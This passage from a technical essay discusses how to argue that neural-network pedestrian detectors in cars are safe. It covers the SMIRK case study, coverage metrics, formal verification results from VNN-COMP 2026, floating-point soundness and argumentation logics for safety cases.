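SMIRK's simulator comes close to providing a specification, because it records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. For every frame it can generate, the task can be stated precisely as drawing a box around those pixels. But this defines "pedestrian" as one of eight animated figures, and images from real roads don't come with such a record.

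The unreadable parameters are a separate problem. They are why SMIRK's team could learn about the cones only by testing.

Secrecy is the only one of the three obstacles that a supplier can choose to remove. A carmaker may buy a camera unit whose manufacturer discloses neither the network nor the training images. Locherer and colleagues, who write about industrial machinery, point out that the EU's AI Act provides for assessors to get access to the data and the model when they examine an AI-based safety component. Borg and colleagues published the code, the trained networks, 185 gigabytes of images and the safety case. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and none would commit to hosting the data.

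Because SMIRK is open, anyone can repeat its tests, search for bad labels, or notice that the training images show only three people. But this openness does not make its parameters readable or define what a pedestrian is.

If someone could read the detector and found that it looks for an upright shape with a torso above two legs, a reviewer would see that it may overlook people in wheelchairs or long coats. This would be a big improvement, because code review would work again. But the reviewer would be comparing the rule with a personal sense of what pedestrians look like, and could not show that the list of exceptions was complete. Proving the detector correct would still require a specification. With a complete specification, engineers could automatically check the outputs of a network they cannot read, and might even prove that all of them comply.

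### Training data in place of a specification

SMIRK's team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage has a GSN template for its part of the safety case.

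AMLAS treats the data as an encoded specification. Each image's label gives the right output for one input, and a large collection of labelled images serves in place of the general rule that nobody can write. Developers must then argue that the collection is relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurately labelled.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs, using invented figures. They start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, consider frame rates and braking distances, and derive three safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then translate these into a requirement developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

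For a single type of object, average precision is the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of detections that are correct (precision) against the share of signs that the detector finds (recall), as the score needed for a detection varies. Imagine a detector that never raises a false alarm and draws perfect boxes, but finds only 90% of the signs at any setting. Its average precision is

$$1\times 0.9+0\times 0.1=0.9$$

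so it meets the training requirement. If the test frames are those with a sign within 80 metres, it misses 10% of them, twice what the safety requirement allows. The training requirement therefore does not imply the safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues do tell developers to justify the threshold by showing that it secures all three safety requirements, and for 0.90 that justification would fail. Formal logic is useful at this step, since both requirements are precise and the claim that one implies the other is either valid or not.

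Logic helps less with the data. In the example, experts list six features that could affect the detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, and the images must include every viable combination. There are up to $4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3=1{,}728$ combinations for each type of sign. Meeting this requirement would show only that the data cover the listed features, and snow is not one of them. The developers also need a premise that lets them generalize from the images they have to those they lack. Cheng and colleagues needed such a premise in their proof too.

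### Why no level of neuron coverage is enough

Because code coverage is uninformative for networks, researchers have tried to measure how much of the network itself the tests exercise. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output for a given image is its activation. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of program statements that tests have run. For a set of test images $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is

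$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ a_n(x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for image $x$, and $t$ is a threshold. The ten inputs that ran all the code in *DeepXplore* gave a neuron coverage below 34%, so the measure does at least distinguish a tiny test set from a larger one.

A high value is much harder to interpret. Raising $t$ lowers the coverage of the same tests without making them worse. Neurons also work in combination. Two images might together activate all ten neurons of a small layer, which gives 100% coverage, but they would produce at most two of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns of neurons above or below the threshold. A program statement that has never run may hide a fault, but nobody has shown that a neuron that stays below the threshold is a comparable gap in testing.

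A safety case that claimed "neuron coverage of 90% is sufficient" would need evidence that networks tested to this level rarely fail in use. Nobody has such evidence. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that coverage measures often correlate only weakly with the detection of errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated earlier experiments and confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage find fewer defects than tests that use the network's gradients, which show how to alter an image to increase the network's error. Coverage of one network also does not measure how components interact, as *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out. Full coverage of SMIRK's detector would not reveal that one wrong rejection by the anomaly detector prevents SMIRK from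 braking for that pedestrian.

More refined measures can also have problems. Neural Coverage drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' activations vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron the activations 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two further tests with activations 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the other two tests are ignored and the score stays at 100, but if 5 and −5 come first, all four count and it ends at 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so developers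 cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Burton does not expect any one method to replace the missing evidence, and sorts what developers can collect into four categories. SMIRK has something in each of them:

| Category | What it covers | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | How often the component fails in representative tests | It missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of frames within 50 metres |
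| Weaknesses of the network | Where errors occur and what triggers them | It missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image |
| Measures during operation | Checks that catch errors while the car is driving | The anomaly detector and the handwritten rules |
| Measures during design | Better data, a different network or a narrower ODD | Training images with cylinders, and roads without other traffic |

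An average can hide a network's weaknesses. In the independent test of SMIRK, the anomaly detector added 2,762 missed frames, all within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues report that 2,546 of these showed the same figure, a male construction worker. The test used three figures in the same scripted scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the frames within 50 metres. On that assumption, the component missed the construction worker in more than 8% of his frames in that range. This is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. A system that misses road workers more often than other people would be a serious problem on a real road.

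The likely cause is the training data, which showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Work clothes may have been unfamiliar enough to trigger the anomaly detector. The test results identify the figure but do not show whether the colour, the outline or something else caused the result.

Burton also expresses the combination of evidence in symbols. For a test set $S$ taken from the possible inputs $I$, the condition for one piece of evidence is

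$$S\subseteq I\;\wedge\;\forall j\in S:\ A(j)\;\Rightarrow\;E(S,M)\ge VT$$

$A(j)$ means that input $j$ meets the assumptions, for example by belonging to the ODD. $E(S,M)$ is the measured result for model $M$, and $VT$ is the target. Taken literally, the formula is too easy to satisfy, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. A test set containing only night images, which SMIRK's ODD excludes, would satisfy it whatever the result. The intended meaning must be that the inputs meet the assumptions and the result reaches the target, which requires "and" in place of the arrow.

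Once all the conditions hold, developers infer that the failure rate is acceptable. Burton marks this step as inductive, calls the gap between the conditions and the conclusion a "leap of faith", and wants developers to choose evidence that makes it as small as possible. Different kinds of evidence help, as the construction worker example shows. But developers have no established way to measure how much each additional piece narrows the gap, and a property that hardly correlates with failures, such as neuron coverage, may not narrow it at all. Burton expects that for many applications a convincing argument will be possible only if developers lower the requirements on the network, for example by restricting where the car may drive.

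### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to provide some of what code review would. Some highlight the pixels that influenced an output, and others search for parts of the network that respond to a concept people understand, such as legs.

Burton and colleagues tried the latter on a network they had trained to detect pedestrians in photographs of city streets. They looked for feature maps (grids of activations inside the network) that responded to the lower half of the body. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten selected feature maps were active in that area for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before it was covered, and for 5% to 25% afterward. The team concluded that the network had learned features for particular body parts, which a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed.

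This result is interesting but weak as safety evidence. Covering someone's legs also replaces a detailed part of the image with a plain patch, so a feature map that responds to any kind of detail would become less active too. Covering the upper half for comparison would have helped rule out this explanation. The experiment also leaves open whether the network needs these feature maps to find people. In the paper's example image, the network still detects a woman whose lower half is covered.

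An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the network used to produce its output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, because people find legs a sensible reason for detecting a pedestrian whether or not the network relies on them. Researchers could test the leg explanation directly by switching off the supposed leg features and counting how many detections disappear. If hardly any do, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

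SMIRK's construction worker would be a good case for this approach. An explanation method might highlight the worker's clothes, and the team could then change the clothes in the simulator and rerun the same scenarios. If the misses disappeared, the rerun would give the safety case good evidence about the cause. The team would have used the explanation only to choose what to test. Burton likewise treats such methods as a complement to other analyses, because they may not measure anything that leads to failures.

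### Driving models without a separate perception output

SMIRK's detector produces a box that engineers can compare with the pedestrian's true position. End-to-end driving models, such as Wayve's AV2.0, use a single network for the whole driving task and need not produce any such output. Vision-language-action models also accept instructions in ordinary language and can describe their actions in words.

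In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed two templates for arguing that these systems are safe. They worked mainly from SimLingo, a camera-only model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The templates address the risk that a passenger might ask for something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian. One is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the argument by driving situation, and the hazard analysis behind them lists nine situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing.

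Whether an instruction is dangerous usually depends on what is around the car. An instruction to overtake is harmless on an empty road but can be fatal when another car is approaching. The claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions therefore relies on a premise about perception. If it refuses to overtake, it may have registered the approaching car, or it may refuse most requests to overtake. Engineers could test this by running the same scene with and without the other car, which is easy in a simulator. The nine situations are less helpful here because they describe what the car is doing, and whether a network overlooks someone depends at least as much on light, distance and clothing.

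The safety case for SimLingo includes the goal that the system properly processes camera information. SMIRK's team could turn a similar goal into a limit on missed frames. For SimLingo, engineers have no detections to count, so they have to judge perception by how the car drives. That can mislead them, because a car that stops at a red light may have overlooked the pedestrian on the crossing in front of it. It also gives them fewer observations, just as testing whole approaches to a stopped car does. Yu and colleagues plan to extend their templates to inconsistencies in perception.

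SimLingo's commentary does not fill the gap by itself, because it is another output of the network. If a comment is that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether there is one, but the comment is faithful only if the pedestrian caused the car to slow down. The same difficulty arises if developers train an end-to-end model to draw boxes around pedestrians as an additional task. They can measure how often the boxes are right, but this supports a claim about the car only if the driving commands depend on the boxes. In SMIRK, the code guarantees this dependence, because the brake manager acts only on a confirmed detection. In an end-to-end model, the commands and the boxes may come from different features of the image, so the model could draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still fail to brake.

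## Proving properties of the network itself

The parameters of SMIRK's detector do not change after training, so the detector is an exactly defined mathematical function. Engineers can therefore prove theorems about its outputs even though nobody can tell from the parameters why it produces them.

### The verification problem

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a specification for a network as a pair of conditions, $\Phi$ on the input and $\Psi$ on the output. For a network $f$, the verification problem is to prove or refute

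$$\forall x:\ \Phi(x)\rightarrow\Psi(f(x))$$

A test checks this formula for a single $x$. A proof covers every $x$ that meets $\Phi$, even if there are infinitely many.

The value of the proof depends on the two conditions. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Because every input has a meaning, engineers could write ten properties that cover whole ranges of situations. Nobody can write such a specification for pedestrians in camera images, so researchers usually try to prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to a particular image $x_0$ do not change the network's answer:

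$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x))=\mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

The left side means that no colour value in $x$ differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to one or two steps on that scale. The standard on the right side is the network's own answer for $x_0$, so the formula doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian.

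### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and produces a score $y$:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+0.5$$

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. In the original image, $x_1=0.7$ and $x_2=0.2$, so the score is 1. Suppose a score above 0.75 counts as a detection. Does the score always stay above 0.75 if each pixel can change by up to 0.1?

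The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the previous ones:

- $x_1$ lies in $[0.6,\,0.8]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.1,\,0.3]$.
- $x_1-x_2$ lies in $[0.3,\,0.7]$, and so does $h_1$.
- $x_1+x_2-1$ lies in $[-0.3,\,0.1]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0,\,0.1]$.
- $y$ is at least $0.3-0.1+0.5=0.7$.

This bound does not prove that the score stays above 0.75, although the score's true minimum is 0.8. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.6$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.8$.

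A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Since $x_1-x_2$ is never negative here, $h_1$ is exactly $x_1-x_2$. The second neuron has a kink in its range, so the method replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it:

$$h_2\le 0.25\,(x_1+x_2-1)+0.075$$

Substituting both into the formula for $y$ gives

$$y\ \ge\ 0.75\,x_1-1.25\,x_2+0.675\ \ge\ 0.75$$

with the minimum at $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$. The score is now certain to be at least 0.75, but the detection needs a score above that.

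The last step is to consider the second neuron's two states separately. If $x_1+x_2\le1$, the neuron is inactive, so $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1-x_2+0.5$, which is at least 0.8. If $x_1+x_2\ge1$, it is active, so $y=1.5-2x_2$, which is at least 0.9. One of these cases must apply, so the score never falls below 0.8 and the detection is preserved.

### Why some proofs take seconds and others never finish

The first two calculations are forms of bound propagation. They are fast because they pass through the network once without splitting it into cases. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Logicians use "sound" for arguments, but here it describes a program. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete.

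Branch and bound is a complete method that works by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first propagates bounds. If they are too loose, it picks a neuron that could be active or inactive, splits the problem in two, and propagates bounds again in each half. It continues until it has proved the property in every branch or found an input that violates it. In principle, this always succeeds for ReLU networks, because once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the verifier can compute its exact minimum.

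Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The problem is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, good bounds determine the state of most neurons without splitting into cases. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the fastest needed two seconds or less for most of them.

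### What verifiers could do in 2026

These results come from an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on eleven teams, up from eight in the previous year's report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

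| Problem set | Network parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys the written properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Answer survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Answer survives small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 detector | not stated | Object remains detected | 66 | 0 | 6 |
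| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Answer survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | Distance estimate remains close to the intended distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 18 times as many parameters as SMIRK's detector, yet α,β-CROWN solved 15 of its 18 problems in under 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each. The size of the allowed input change matters a great deal, because a wider range leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

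Results also depend on how the network was trained. The traffic sign networks store most of their parameters as plus or minus one to save memory, and the most accurate of them recognises 96% of the German test signs. Even so, α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changed the network's answer in 36 of 45 problems, usually within six seconds. A camera might never record such an image. A refutation shows that the neighbourhood contains at least one image that changes the answer, but whether a carmaker meets its crash target depends on how often such images occur.

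Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe several such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier can prove for 66.0% that the answer is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 2 steps per colour value. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained without this aim classify well over 90% correctly. In 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on networks of this kind, the verifier had not produced a result after 1,000 seconds.

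### From classifiers to object detectors

The detector in the competition is much simpler than those in cars. Its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels. Most of the 66 proofs took about two seconds.

The property also requires only that at least one box with a high enough score still identify the object. It allows any number of extra boxes where there is nothing, so a proof addresses missed pedestrians but not ghost braking. The proof applies to the network's raw output, so a later check such as SMIRK's anomaly detector could still discard the box that identifies the object.

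*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detectors as being at an early stage, and attributes the difficulty partly to how detectors remove duplicate boxes. A detector usually draws several boxes around the same object, then deletes those that overlap a higher-scoring box. A tiny change in two scores can reverse their order, so that a different box is kept.

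Box positions are also hard to verify, and *VerifIoU* (2024) is an early attempt to verify how well boxes still overlap their objects after a perturbation. Suppose a pedestrian's label extends from 0 to 40 pixels across the image. A verifier has proved that the predicted box always has the right height, with its left edge between −5 and 5 and its right edge between 35 and 45. Interval arithmetic divides the smallest possible intersection, 30 pixels wide, by the largest possible union, 50 pixels wide, which gives an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.6. But no single box produces both extremes. The worst possible box runs from 5 to 35 and has an IoU of 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.7, interval arithmetic would fail to prove that the box is acceptable, even though every possible box meets the cut-off.

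The containment property that Cheng and colleagues used in place of IoU is easier to verify. If the post-processor multiplies the width by 4/3 and keeps the centre fixed, the box contains the label whenever

$$7l\le r\qquad\text{and}\qquad 7r-l\ge 240$$

where $l$ and $r$ are the predicted left and right edges. Both conditions are linear, and both hold throughout the proven ranges. The result would be a proof of safe detection in Cheng and colleagues' sense for every image in the neighbourhood, assuming that the label contains the pedestrian.

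Lébé and colleagues try to make the network less sensitive by design. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

If $L=1$ and a pedestrian's score is 0.3 above the threshold, no change of size below 0.3 can remove the detection. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a limit for the whole network, so designers can control $L$ by constraining each layer. Lébé and colleagues constrained the part of a detector that classifies objects but not the part that positions the boxes. They offer no certificate and instead tested the detector on images altered to cause errors. When they also trained it on such images, its mean average precision under unfamiliar kinds of alteration was up to 15 points higher than that of an ordinary detector with the same training. This result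 is encouraging, but it comes from tests and may not hold for alterations they did not try.

### Camera movement, lighting and weather

Small independent changes to pixels are a fair model of sensor noise but a poor model of a car's movement, which changes many pixels a lot, in a coordinated way.

The competition's problems for indoor classifiers concern tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The car in Salay and colleagues' stopped-car study travels 1.11 metres between frames, more than 100,000 times as far. For each camera movement, the designers computed the lowest and highest value each pixel could take, and the verifier considered all combinations of values within those ranges. A proof for this larger set also covers the real movement, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together, so the six refutations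 do not necessarily reveal real failures.

This method fails for larger movements. At the edge of a dark coat against a bright sky, shifting the image by one pixel can turn dark into bright, so the range for that pixel covers almost everything. A better approach is to describe the movement with a few numbers and compute the image from them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign, changes when the camera views it from another position. A person isn't flat, so moving the camera also reveals surfaces that the original image doesn't show.

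Lighting and weather raise the same issue. A uniform change in brightness is fairly easy to describe because it needs only one number. But a lower sun also casts new shadows, and fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so an accurate formula needs information about the scene.

Some researchers use a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle ahead at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the intended distance for every generator input in a small range. This property is much closer to what a carmaker wants to know. α,β-CROWN refuted it in 12 of 21 problems. A proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce. To apply it to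 the road, the carmaker would need the premise that the generator can reproduce whatever the camera will see, including any delivery tricycles.

### Certificates that rely on sampling

Some methods avoid analysing the network's interior and give up certainty in return. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the same answer for at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

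$$R=\sigma z_p$$

can alter the most common answer. Here $z_p$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values.

The formula is a theorem, but developers have to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a test without errors. With $\sigma=0.25$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1, $R$ is then about 0.69. For a colour image of SMIRK's size, changing every value by one step out of 255 is a change of about 4.1, which would be too large for the certificate to cover.

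Smoothing works for networks of any size, but the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. A car would therefore have to use the vote while driving. At ten frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, it would have to run the network 10,000 times a second.

Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction on networks too large for their exact methods, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to measure how uncertain a detector is about a runway's position. Its guarantee holds only on average, as does the one for Andéol and colleagues' margins. A robustness proof, by contrast, covers every altered version of one image but does not cover other images.

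### What a robustness theorem adds to a safety case

Suppose a verifier proves that a pedestrian remains detected in a particular frame after any change of up to two steps per colour value. Even a CIFAR-10 image, with only 3,072 colour values, has up to $5^{3072}$ such variants, or about $10^{2147}$. The proof covers all of them, which no test could do, so it leaves no sampling error within this set. If the camera's noise stays below two steps, the safety case can rule out noise as a reason for losing the pedestrian in that frame. Dong and colleagues' reliability model could also use the result, because it shows that the error rate is zero in one small cell of inputs, provided the original detection was correct.

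That proviso matters because robustness and correctness are independent. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. SMIRK's rejections of the construction worker may also be robust, and proving that small changes to the image never reverse them would not make road workers safer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and provably robust. This measure again assumes that the labels are right.

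The theorem also covers almost none of the images the car will record. When the car moves forward, most edges in the image shift, and the next frame lies outside the neighbourhood. Developers can verify a sample of frames to estimate how often the detector is correct and robust on the road. This applies a stricter test to each frame than ordinary testing does, but the resulting estimate has the same weaknesses.

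The time needed for that stricter test varies widely. Verifying all of SMIRK's 208,884 test frames on one machine would take about five days at two seconds per frame, or about seven years at 18 minutes per frame. The developers would have to repeat the work after retraining, because a theorem about one set of parameters does not apply to another. Repeating it can still be far cheaper than driving millions of kilometres again.

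VNN-LIB 2.0, a newer specification format, may help with retraining. It can express properties of several networks, or of one network applied to several inputs. For example, developers could try to prove that a new detector never misses a pedestrian that the old one would find in the same neighbourhood of inputs. This would support the claim that the new detector is no worse there, without anyone having to define a pedestrian.

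*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out that the competition's methods treat networks in isolation, so a separate proof about the surrounding system has to specify which properties of the network it assumes.

### The verified model and the chip in the car

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds. With ordinary 32-bit numbers,

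$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0$$

because the format has no room for 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, the result is 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, so the same image can produce slightly different scores.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact model and still give wrong bounds for the deployed network. They also constructed networks whose behaviour changes with the computing environment, and none of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for the deployed versions. Even a verifier that used exact arithmetic would have this problem, because it would analyse the exact model rather than the deployed network.

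For a network that a carmaker trained itself, the differences are usually small. In the two-pixel example, the proven minimum of 0.8 is 0.05 above the threshold, and a single 32-bit rounding error in numbers of this size is about 800,000 times smaller than that margin. Such a proof will probably still hold after deployment, but a large network rounds millions of times, so the margin alone doesn't guarantee it. A carmaker that buys a finished network has more reason to worry, since someone could have built in a dependence on the environment.

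Several methods can narrow the gap. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding in the certificate itself. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which developers can limit the rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that analyse the code that runs the network. These tools can catch surprising effects. For example, SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. The tools do not yet scale to large networks.

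The competition has run into the same problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026, they checked counterexamples with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks and did not penalise a proof because of a counterexample that needed the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable, but that the results still depend on the software.

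### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing that a separate program could check. The organisers therefore accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Some problem sets are designed to expose false proofs. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, one for the winner and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

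A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers, another type of image network, in little more than a second each. The winner proved 123. ACT may have found a much better method for these networks, but the designers had removed most problems with counterexamples from this set and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In another set, with images distorted by a generator, eight problems had counterexamples, and ACT received penalties on seven of them.

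Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, a safety case that relies on a verifier needs the premise that the verifier's result is correct. Running a second verifier helps if the two are independent, but they may share code. The competition's winner and a simpler entrant both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, so a bug in that library could make both report the same false proof.

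## Logics in which a conclusion can be withdrawn

In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematical proofs, learning more never removes a conclusion. If the premises $\Gamma$ imply a claim $\varphi$, they still imply it after someone adds another premise $\psi$:

$$\text{if}\quad\Gamma\vdash\varphi\quad\text{then}\quad\Gamma\cup\{\psi\}\vdash\varphi$$

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. This property, called monotonicity, suits mathematics but fits safety arguments badly, because the discovery of a new hazard should be able to remove a conclusion. Suppose a carmaker argues that a pedestrian detector is safe because it passed its tests and any detector that passes them is safe. An engineer then notices that the tests contain no rain at night, although the operational design domain (ODD) includes it. If the engineer adds this fact as a third premise, the conclusion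 still follows, and a proof checker will still accept it. If the engineer instead adds that the detector is unsafe, the premises contradict each other but still imply that it is safe.

In classical logic, people have to step outside the logic to find and correct the false premise, which here is that any detector that passes these tests is safe. A non-monotonic logic builds the withdrawal into its rules of inference. For example, its rules can let us conclude by default that a particular bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when someone adds that the bird is a penguin.

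The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of such an argument in 1958. Grounds support a claim through a warrant, a general rule such as "a detector that passes its tests is safe". Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably" weakens the claim, and a rebuttal states exceptions, such as "unless the tests leave out part of the ODD". Toulmin's scheme includes exceptions, but it has no procedure for working out which claims still hold when an exception has exceptions of its own.

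### Arguments that attack each other

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied a procedure that ignores the content of the arguments. It needs only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Take four arguments about the detector:

- A: The detector is safe, because it passed its tests.
- B: The tests contain no night rain.
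- C: The detector has now passed new tests in night rain.
- D: Nobody ever checked the labels on the night-rain images.

Arguments can attack one another in a chain, as when B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set $S$ of arguments if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of $S$. $F(S)$ is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to $S$, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S)=S$. With finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ until the set stops changing.

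Before anyone raises D, the calculation is

$$F(\emptyset)=\{C\},\qquad F(\{C\})=\{A,C\},\qquad F(\{A,C\})=\{A,C\}$$

Nothing attacks C, so it is acceptable from the start. C attacks B, which is the only attacker of A, so A joins in the next round. The grounded extension contains A, and the detector counts as safe. After D arrives, the calculation becomes

$$F(\emptyset)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{B,D\},\qquad F(\{B,D\})=\{B,D\}$$

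D defends B against C, so A is no longer accepted, although nobody has deleted or corrected a premise. This follows the principle Dung takes from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". If someone then checks the labels and finds them accurate, that finding is a fifth argument, which attacks D, and A and C are accepted again.

Two arguments can also attack each other. Suppose D is replaced by a report from a second laboratory, which ran its own night-rain tests and found that the detector failed them. This report and C attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the calculation has no starting point and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets whose members don't attack each other and that counter every attack on a member. Here, one preferred extension contains A and C, and the other contains B and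 the second laboratory's report. A carmaker free to choose between them could pick the one in which the detector is safe. The grounded extension is therefore better for a safety case, because it leaves out both sides of an unresolved conflict.

### Looking inside the arguments

After D is added to the original four arguments, the grounded extension contains B, the argument that the tests contain no night rain, even though the tests do contain night rain by then, only with unreliable labels. The engineers mean that nobody has shown that the detector works in night rain, and they should have worded B that way. Dung's procedure cannot reveal the mistake because it does not take the wording of arguments into account.

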